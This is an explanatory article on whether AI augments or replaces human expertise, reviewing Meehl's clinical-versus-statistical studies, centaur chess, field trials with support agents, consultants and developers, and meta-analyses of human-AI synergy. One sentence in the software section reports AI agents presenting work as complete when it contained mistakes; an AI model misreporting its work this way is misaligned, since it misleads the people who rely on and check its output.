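# Whether AI augments or replaces human expertise, and the risk to organisations of relying on it too much

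## What does it mean for AI to augment an expert rather than replace one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) augments an expert when the expert does a task better with it than alone. It replaces the expert when an organisation uses its output without a person deciding the case. Hospitals, schools, engineering firms, consultancies and customer-service departments now do both, often within a single job. An organisation can go wrong by keeping people in a process where they make the results worse, or by removing the only people who would have noticed a serious mistake or leaving them to approve whatever the AI produces.

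### Expertise, and the jobs it belongs to

Expertise is trained judgement in a field. Some of it is in textbooks, but much of it has never been written down, including the ability to tell when a usual rule does not apply. Researchers have long studied expertise in chess, because results and ratings measure a player's skill so precisely. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) discuss Chase and Simon's work from 1973. Chase and Simon argued that strong players recognise meaningful groupings of pieces at a glance, which leads them to the few moves worth analysing, and that they do not win simply by searching through more moves. Ciancarini and Pareschi add that a competent player also needs to know which knowledge to use when, and when a position calls for more thought.

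A job contains many tasks, and only some of them need this kind of judgement. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) describes prediction as one component of a decision, alongside setting objectives, selecting data, exercising judgement and taking action. Its example is a physician who hands diagnosis to a machine and concentrates on treating the patient. AI has then replaced the physician at one task and, if patients do better, augmented the physician in the job as a whole. It is therefore hard to say whether AI "replaces doctors" without naming the task. Replacing a task can still eliminate jobs. If ten people each spend three tenths of their week on something that AI takes over, seven people can do the rest, unless demand for the work grows.

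The kind of AI also matters, because it affects how researchers can judge the output. Predictive AI forecasts an outcome for a person or case, such as who will reoffend or fall ill, to guide a decision. Researchers can check these forecasts against what later happened. Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content, and includes chatbots and agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps). When the output is something like a consultant's memo, which has no single right answer, somebody has to grade it, and the grade depends on the grader. This discussion assumes AI that works at least some of the time, unlike the products that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call "AI snake oil" because they do not and cannot work as advertised.

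### A person at 70%, an AI at 80%, and the two together at 77%

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. A loan officer alone is right in 70% of cases, the AI alone in 80%, and the officer with the AI's advice in 77%. The officer has gained seven points, so this is augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define synergy as the pair doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. There is no synergy here, because the pair is three points worse than the AI alone. Other researchers call synergy complementarity, and *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) expresses it as two inequalities, one for each partner.

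A bank that only compares its officers' results with and without the tool will see the seven-point improvement and conclude that it has built a good team. It will miss that the software alone would make 30 fewer mistakes per thousand applicants, without the cost of the officers' salaries. Comparing only the AI with the unaided officers is no safer, because it shows which is better alone but not what the two might achieve together.

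Experiments have produced both patterns. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and, in a separate task, identified birds in pictures. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate on each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Augmentation? | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
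| Loan example (invented) | 70% | 80% | 77% | Yes | No |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

How does a pair end up at 77? Take 100 applicants and suppose, for simplicity, that the officer's mistakes and the AI's mistakes fall independently of each other. Both are right in 56 cases and both wrong in 6. In 24 cases only the AI is right, and in 14 only the officer is. The whole effect of the collaboration comes from those 38 disagreements. One way to reach 77 is for the officer to accept the AI's answer in 16 of the 24 cases where it is right, and to stand firm in 5 of the 14 where it is wrong. The 8 correct answers that the officer threw away are under-reliance, meaning the rejection of AI output when it is right. The 9 wrong answers that the officer adopted are overreliance, meaning the following of AI output when it is wrong.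 (The word also covers using AI at all where it performs worse than the alternative.)

An officer who always knew which of the two to believe would reach 94%. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) measures pairs against this stricter, case-by-case benchmark. But assuming that the two make independent errors overstates how well they can do together. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, people and machines may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. They will then tend to make the same mistakes, so each can correct fewer of the other's.

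Researchers can count instances of overreliance. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgement. The same paper lists accepting a wrong recommendation because its source seems authoritative, and becoming less vigilant after a run of accurate outputs. People also follow bad advice for more ordinary reasons, such as having four minutes for a case that needs twenty.

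Most research makes only the comparison that misled the bank. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, but only 171 of those effects came with a test of the AI alone. In that subset, as in the loan example, the person and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the subset may not be typical of the rest. Ciancarini and Pareschi similarly complain that in chess research, evidence that a tool improves human play is often taken as evidence of synergy.

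Still, it is sometimes right to compare experts with and without AI. The 2024 review notes that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and an organisation in that position cannot choose the 80% option. A hospital that must have a doctor decide each diagnosis is choosing between 70% without AI and 77% with it, so it should use the AI.

### What counts as doing better

So far "better" has meant "right more often", but a different measure may give a different verdict. *AutoAnalysis* puts speed, accuracy and quality on a common statistical scale to average them, but warns that this does not make a gain in one worth the same as a gain in another. If the loan officer takes twenty minutes alone and eight with the AI, a bank with a long backlog might want the tool even if accuracy stayed the same.

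Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that the usual definition ignores both the size of the gain and the effort it takes. A pair that reaches 81% after an hour of deliberation per applicant has achieved synergy, but few banks would pay for it. The definition is also purely relative: a person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time achieve synergy if together they are right half the time. A better average can also hide worse decisions for one group of people.

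Rare disasters are harder to deal with because few, if any, will occur in a short trial. In the loan example, the AI alone made 200 errors per thousand cases and the pair made 230. Suppose that 5 of the AI's errors are grave enough to ruin somebody, and that the officer catches most of these, so that the pair makes only 1. If a grave error does five times the harm of an ordinary one, the AI alone still does less harm, with 220 units against 234. If it does ten times the harm, the pair does less, with 239 against 245. The break-even point is eight and a half times. The decision therefore depends on how much worse a grave error is than an ordinary one, which accuracy figures don't measure, and on a difference between 5 grave errors and 1 that could easily be chance in a trial of a thousand cases.

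The percentages also do not measure responsibility. Ferrario and colleagues note that in the usual advisory arrangement, the person remains accountable for the final decision. An applicant whom the bank refuses may reasonably want someone who can explain the refusal and reverse a mistake. This is a reason to give the accountable person the time and authority to overrule the AI, rather than just have them sign off on its advice.

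### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing expert judgement with statistical prediction long before AI. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study in which the sociologist Burgess scored 3,000 former prisoners by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than the score at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a good share of cases undecided.

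The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" prediction meant an expert weighing up the facts in the head, and "statistical" prediction meant a formula combining them in a fixed way. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that in all of the roughly 20 studies available by 1954, the formula did as well as the experts or better. Grove and Meehl's own later count covered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were more accurate in 8, which had no obvious feature in common. "About equal" includes gaps as wide as roughly 50% against 60% correct. Even so, the imbalance is hard to explain away,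 because in most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information and more.

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason for keeping the expert. In his example, a formula predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, because they are too rare to have shown up in the data, and you would be foolish to stick with its prediction. Here a person knows a fact that the formula leaves out and recognises that it is decisive.

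This is a good argument, but it is easy to abuse. On a yes-or-no question, overriding the AI is correct only when the AI is wrong. Overrides therefore increase the number of correct answers only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrides, even though it may be wrong in just a fifth of cases overall. The loan officer in the example overrode the AI in 13 of 100 cases and was right in 5 of them, so the number of correct decisions fell from 80 to 77. Real broken legs easily meet this condition, but hunches that feel like broken legs may not, and the experts in those 136 studies seldom turned their additional information into better predictions. However, those studies mostly compared experts with formulas, so they don't show how well an expert would do after seeing the formula's answer.

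Grove and Meehl agreed that everyone uses both expert judgment and formulas in research, but they rejected the reply that professionals "use both" in individual cases. Somebody has to combine the facts about a particular patient or parole applicant into one prediction, and when the expert and the formula disagree, only one can be followed.

### Human-computer chess teams

For a while, chess seemed to show that people could defer to a machine intelligently. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he tried a format in which each player consulted a chess program during the game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that he had beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but that they drew 3–3 when both used computers. The programs had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

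In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Such teams soon became known as centaurs. They beat the strongest computers playing alone, and Kasparov writes that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won the event. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398; a grandmaster is usually rated around 2500. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the machines to look deeply into the right positions.

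*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaur teams consistently took first place across eight freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although the programs of the day already played better than any human. The evidence on the quality of their moves is slightly less favourable. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later and stronger program to grade games from the period. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 best performances as measured by how often they chose that program's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

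Krakowski and colleagues followed the same chess players across ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments, in which people play with the help of chess programs called engines, and engine-only tournaments, in which people still choose and tune the engines. Once engines were involved, skill at ordinary chess no longer explained who won. Skill at working with engines did, and it was unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional chess ability. Engines had replaced grandmasters at choosing moves and created a new task, managing engines, at which quite different people excelled.

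Computers have since taken over that task too. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), reports that engines have for years been too strong for partnership with a human to make sense, and that where choosing between engines still helps, a program now does the choosing. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts today's engines at about 3600 on the Elo rating scale. The best humans are rated a little above 2800. If the two ratings are comparable, a gap of 800 points means the weaker side can expect to score about one point in a hundred games.

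Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulations suggest why the partnership faded. They paired a program that imitates human players with an engine that had learned only by playing against itself, and had a third program, the "manager", pick a move whenever the two disagreed. When the partners were about equally strong, they scored 0.40 and 0.35 alone against a common opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The team scored 0.48 with a strong chess engine as manager, and 0.54 with a manager trained only to learn which partner to trust in which position. When the engine partner became much stronger, neither manager could make the team outscore that engine playing alone. Yet a manager allowed to play out the consequences of each choice in advance still gained a good deal from the human-like partner, which suggests that the weaker player still had some better moves but the other two managers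 could not pick them out.

Chess differs from most expert work in that both players, as Kasparov says, see all the data all the time. A human partner therefore never knows a fact about the position that the engine lacks, unlike the human in Meehl's broken-leg example. A doctor, however, may hear something from a patient's daughter that appears in no record the AI can access. How much the chess teams' results tell us about medicine depends on how often that happens, and on whether the doctor can tell such a fact from a hunch.

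## Do people do better work with AI than without it, and who gains most?

AI's effect on the work of support agents and programmers is harder to measure than its effect on the play of chess players, who are rated after every game. The most useful evidence comes from employers and researchers who gave AI to some people and either withheld it from others or gave it to them later. In most of these comparisons, people got more done with AI, and beginners gained the most. Some experts gained nothing or did worse.

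### Customer-support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company as it introduced an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The agents, most in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small US businesses by text chat. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem. The assistant was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT that its maker had trained further on the company's past chats. It suggested replies during the chat and linked to relevant technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

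Agents with the assistant resolved 0.30 more problems per hour, a gain of 15% on a base of about two. Their chats were 8.5% shorter, and they handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved (82% beforehand) and their customers' satisfaction barely changed. Agents on the same team started using the assistant in different months because the company had only two trainers and a limited number of licences. The economists compared the change in each agent's output with the change among colleagues who did not have it at the time. Managers decided who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but 22 agents picked at random for an early pilot showed similar gains.

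The gains varied widely between agents. The weakest fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour. The strongest fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

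The assistant sometimes failed for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, and the economists used these outages to test whether new agents had learned anything or were just sending what it wrote. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, not among those who had mostly ignored them. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* interprets this as a sign that the assistant did not deskill the workforce. The evidence is limited, because outages were rare and did not happen at random, the estimates are noisy, and the economists could measure only how long a chat took, not whether the agent solved the problem. The result also covers only a few months of use, mainly by people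 who were still learning the job, so it cannot show whether experts lose skill over years.

A more recent field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, had less encouraging results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI assistance improved agents' interactions with customers, even beyond the stage where the AI directly helped, but the agents did not resolve more of their customers' problems. The assistant also disrupted the way the best agents worked and somewhat worsened their performance. Both the American company and Alibaba therefore have reason to ask whether their strongest agents should use such tools at all.

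### Consultants

Consultants do more varied work than support agents, and its quality is harder to grade. Dell'Acqua et al. (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of those below management level. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar task without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

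One group of 18 tasks covered the development and launch of a new product. Consultants who had GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. Those who had scored below average at baseline improved by 43%, against 17% for the stronger consultants.

The researchers designed the other task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to solve a business case by checking spreadsheet figures against interviews. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with it. On average, the gap is 19 percentage points, a relative drop of about 23%, although people often quote it as "19% less likely to be correct".

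Dell'Acqua et al. call the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier". AI may help with one task and do harm on the next, even when the two seem about equally difficult and belong to the same project. This makes overreliance easy, because a consultant who has just had eighteen good drafts from GPT-4 has no obvious reason to distrust the nineteenth. The experiment does not show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the case for its difficulty to the AI and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer model might well solve that case, but consultants would then have to find out again where the frontier lies.

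### Software developers

The most striking evidence against augmentation comes from software, as does the most striking evidence that this has since changed. In early 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers decided at random which tasks allowed AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools*, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, so an employer who relied on their estimates would have thought AI was helping.

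METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents, and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The results were very different and much harder to interpret.

| Developers | Start of trial | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original group | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
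| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

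A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it would speed up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would cut seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, saving 31 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found a speedup of 6% across the sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. It covered only tasks that developers had submitted, so it cannot show how much time AI would have saved on the ones they withheld.

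METR also struggled to tell how long developers spent on each task, because they increasingly set an agent to work on one task and did something else while they waited. METR concludes in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up materially, but that its trial can no longer measure by how much. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence of a speed-up, though weaker than it seems, because the first group liked tools that were slowing them down.

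By autumn 2026, AI companies were using agents in their own work on a far larger scale than in any of those trials. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published figures on its own use of Claude in October as part of its filing for a stock-market listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, and engineers were spending more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work.

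Claude writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code is close to replacement for that task, but it is harder to say how much more productive it has made the engineers. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code goes into use without human changes. The amount of code is also a poor measure of output, since making a program 45 times as long does not make it 45 times as valuable. And Anthropic compared its engineers' output with that of a time when the company had a fifth of the staff and a small fraction of the revenue, so the comparison cannot separate Claude's contribution from the other changes.

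OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, comes closer to measuring finished work by estimating how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring the company's model training runs, 35% for launching those runs, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. This unevenness looks much like what the consultants faced, though these tasks were far harder. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that agents sometimes presented work as complete when it contained mistakes that took a person substantial effort to correct.

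OpenAI warned in its report that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's newest model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

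These figures do not compare the same people with and without AI, as METR was trying to do, but they make it implausible that the 19% slowdown still applies to developers who use the best tools. A company deciding today whether to give AI to its programmers should put little weight on the early-2025 result, except as evidence that people are bad at judging their own speed.

### Why beginners often gain more, and when experts do

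Beginners gain more when the AI can supply something they lack and experts already have. The support assistant had learned from chats labelled by outcome and by whether they came from top agents. It could therefore pass on habits that good agents may never have written down, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis. After the assistant arrived, the wording of weaker agents' chats moved closer to that of the strongest, who were getting a version of their own advice. Agents also gained more on problems they had met less often. Allowing for how common a problem was overall, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant shortened chats by 15% on the problems an agent had met least often and by 10% on those the agent had met most often.

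The same mechanism can make a strong agent worse. Suppose a weak agent's replies deserve 50 marks out of 100, a strong agent's 80, and the assistant's 75. If both agents send what the assistant proposes, the weak agent gains 25 marks and the strong one loses 5. The strongest agents increased their use of the suggestions as fast as anyone else, even though the quality of their work had slipped a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some of them accepted an adequate reply because it was quicker than writing a better one. Worse replies from the strongest agents could eventually hurt the weaker agents too, because the AI keeps learning from the best agents' conversations.

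Customer support has another feature that suits beginners: a bad suggestion soon reveals itself, because the customer still cannot log in. When mistakes are harder to see, somebody has to check the output, and a beginner may not be able to. Whether AI saves time then depends on how long the task takes by hand, how often the AI gets it right and how long a check takes. If a failed attempt is worthless and the person has to start again, AI saves time only when

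*chance that the AI succeeds × time by hand > time to instruct the AI and check its work.*

In October, OpenAI's agent succeeded at 46% of tasks that take about three hours by hand. At that rate, an expert who needs 15 minutes per task to instruct the agent and check the result would spend 25 hours doing so for 100 three-hour tasks, and another 162 hours doing the 54 failed tasks by hand. The total would be 187 hours, compared with 300 without the agent. At March's success rate of 23%, it would be 256 hours. Even at October's rate, someone who needs an hour and a half per task to instruct and check would spend 312 hours, more than doing everything by hand. A beginner who cannot tell a good result from a bad one would finish very quickly but hand over 54 faulty pieces of work.

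Expertise therefore affects how much time AI saves in two ways. Experts work faster without AI, which leaves less time for it to save. This may help explain why METR's first group, who knew their projects so well, did not benefit. Expertise also makes checking faster and more reliable, which matters more as agents take on longer tasks whose mistakes are harder to spot. An engineer who can review the work of five agents gets five times as much out of that skill as one who reviews only one agent's work.

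There is less direct evidence for this reversal than for the advantage of beginners. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often, within the same kind of task, when the request needed more scientific expertise. This fits the idea that expert judgement matters most on hard requests, but the study measured how scientists use ChatGPT, not whether the more expert ones got better results. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, and the gap had widened since September. Some people evidently find much more for agents to do than others, but the spending figures do not show whether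 these are the most expert researchers.

### What happens to the value of the skills that remain

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that when AI does part of an expert's job, whether the rest of the expert's skill becomes more or less valuable depends on which part the AI does. These two MIT economists define expertise as the ability to do particular tasks, which earns higher pay because not everybody has it. If a machine takes over the simple tasks in a job, the worker spends more time on the hard ones, fewer people are qualified for what is left, and pay rises. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the rest and pay falls.

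Their model places tasks on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the expertise they require. A worker at 0.7 can do every task up to 0.7 and none above it. A job is a bundle of tasks, and whoever holds it must be able to do all the tasks that machines do not. Suppose the hardest task in a job is at 0.6 and machines can do everything up to 0.3. Then only the 40% of workers above 0.6 can hold the job, and they produce more because machines do the easier parts. In the model, improving machines continue to augment these workers until the machines reach 0.6. At that point anybody can do what remains, so the workers' expertise becomes worthless in that job and the wage falls.

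Autor and Thompson use accounting clerks as an example of work that rose in value and inventory clerks as an example of work that fell. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs, but those tasks were the easier part of an accounting clerk's work and the harder part of an inventory clerk's. Suppose each job has just two tasks, with invented difficulty scores out of 10. An accounting clerk records transactions (4) and decides how to treat unusual ones (8), while an inventory clerk works out prices (4) and counts the stock (1). When a computer takes over the two tasks that score 4, the average difficulty of the accounting clerk's work rises from 6 to 8, and that of the inventory clerk's falls from 2.5 to 1.

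American pay and employment moved as this predicts. Between 1980 and 2018, the average hourly pay of bookkeepers and of accounting and auditing clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. The pay of stock and inventory clerks fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018, and estimated the expertise each task required from how rare and specialised the words in its description were. They concede that the accounting jobs may instead have been lost because clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. They assume this away in their model.

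The newer evidence supports one of the model's two predictions and leaves the other untested. The support assistant did some of the hard part of the job, working out what was wrong and what would probably fix it. The model predicts that this should open the job to less experienced people, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did perform as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The model also predicts that pay should fall, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring. They point out that a company could respond by hiring more beginners, or by looking for an AI that replaces the agents altogether.

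The consultants fit Autor and Thompson's account less neatly. GPT-4 did much of the drafting and left them to notice when its analysis was wrong, a skill that should gain value by this account. But around a third of those with AI got the difficult case wrong, although most of those without it got it right. Consultants who could do the analysis themselves did not always do it once they had a plausible answer. The chess tournaments raise a related doubt, since skill at ordinary chess did not predict who would be good at managing engines. Autor and Thompson rank all workers on a single scale, on which the more expert person can do everything the less expert person can. If checking and directing AI is a separate skill, some experts will lose the simple parts of their job and be worse than other people at what remains.

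In software and AI research, agents have so far taken over more of the simpler work, like watching a training run, than of the hard work. The model would then predict higher pay for the remaining engineers and researchers, and fewer people able to do the job. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but this doesn't contradict the prediction, because its revenue grew far faster and the prediction is about whole occupations. A stronger reason for caution is that the data end in 2018, and computers in that period mostly followed rules written by programmers. Generative AI learns from examples, including examples of judgement that experts cannot put into words, so it may reach the hard tasks much sooner.

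This may already have begun at OpenAI. Infobae reports that the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that Codex had identified key insights, and another said that their own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in two other areas still credited people with every idea they named, and some complained that agents lack "research taste". But one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. If they lose it, research will have reached the point in Autor and Thompson's model where automation stops raising the value of an expert's skill and starts to destroy it.

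## When does a person with AI beat both the person and the AI alone?

Most trials of support agents, consultants and programmers did not test the AI alone, so they could show that people did better with AI but not that the pair beat both the person and the AI alone. The evidence on that comes mainly from smaller experiments that compare a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. But it does better in a large minority of cases, and much depends on which mistakes the person and the AI share and whose answer is used when they disagree.

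### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 of these experiments in 2024, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many tested several versions of an AI tool or scored the work in several ways, so the review covered 370 comparisons. About nine in ten comparisons concerned a decision, such as whether a video was fake or what illness a patient had. In over 95% of the set-ups, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final choice.

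The experimenters scored performance in percentages, minutes and marks out of seven, so the reviewers converted everything to a common measure, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out individual scores are), with a correction for small samples. Suppose loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In the earlier example, the officer with AI scored 7 points higher than the officer alone, a g of 0.7, and 3 points lower than the AI alone, a g of −0.3. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

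The invented officer is fairly typical. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The 0.64 is probably somewhat too high, because the reviewers found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for the second comparison.

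Experiments from 2023 had better results than those from 2020 (g = 0.11 against −0.56), which raised the hope that researchers were learning how to combine people and AI. *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis of generative AI, gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro and colleagues found a g of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18) in an almost entirely different set of studies. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some entries are probably wrong, but such errors are unlikely to have reproduced the pattern of a review done by hand.

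Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation between results in the 2024 review, so the averages hide real differences between experiments. In 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured the accuracy of decisions, or 44%, the person and the AI together beat either one alone. The kind of task and the relative strength of the person and the AI affected the results, but showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference on average.

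### Creative work and divided work

In 34 of the comparisons, participants produced something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. In these tasks, the person and AI together did better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19), whereas in decision tasks they did worse (g = −0.27). The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the 0.19 is not (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). The press release for the review, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), describes creative collaborations as often better than either partner alone, which is a stronger claim than these 34 comparisons can support.

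Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks are easier to split between a person and an AI than decisions are. Designing an image takes an idea and then a lot of routine detail, so the person can supply the idea and the AI the detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose one of the two answers.

Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an early form of selective automation, an AI classified the images it was predicted to get right and passed the rest to a person. This also beat both the person and the AI alone. In the third,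 people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own summaries (4.7) but worse than those people wrote themselves (5.8).

Many offices now work that way, with the AI drafting and a person editing. The summary experiment is a single, fairly old result, but it is a good reason not to assume that dividing the work is enough, because the AI had taken over the part that people did better. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work showed more synergy than those that did not, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such experiments may also differ in other ways.

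### Which partner is stronger

In the 2024 review, the result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Even so, people improved more over working alone when the AI was the better partner (0.74) than when it was not (0.40).

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They may be right, but the pattern would appear even if they were not. In the loan example, both partners were right in 56 cases out of 100, only the AI in 24 and only the officer in 14. Suppose the officer accepts the AI's answer in half of the disagreements where the AI is right, and in a fifth of those where it is wrong. The pair is then right in 56 + 12 + 11.2 cases out of 100, or about 79%, just below the AI's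 80%.

If we swap the accuracies, so that the officer is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, and leave the officer's habits as they were, the total becomes 56 + 7 + 19.2, or about 82%, which is synergy. The officer is no better at spotting the AI's mistakes than before, but people who mostly stick to their own answers lose less by doing so when those answers are good.

Each improvement in AI makes it the stronger partner on more tasks, as happened in chess. On those tasks, a person can still add something, but only by overriding the AI selectively and well.

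### Whether people get a chance to learn

People can learn to do that only if they find out when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the average looks so poor partly because experimenters seldom let participants learn this way. Their reanalysis, which first appeared in December 2025, covers the same 74 papers as the 2024 review. In a typical experiment, participants went through about 30 cases in a single session. They had no practice and never learned the correct answers. An AI that is right 80% of the time would make about six mistakes in those 30 cases, and participants would not be told which answers were wrong.

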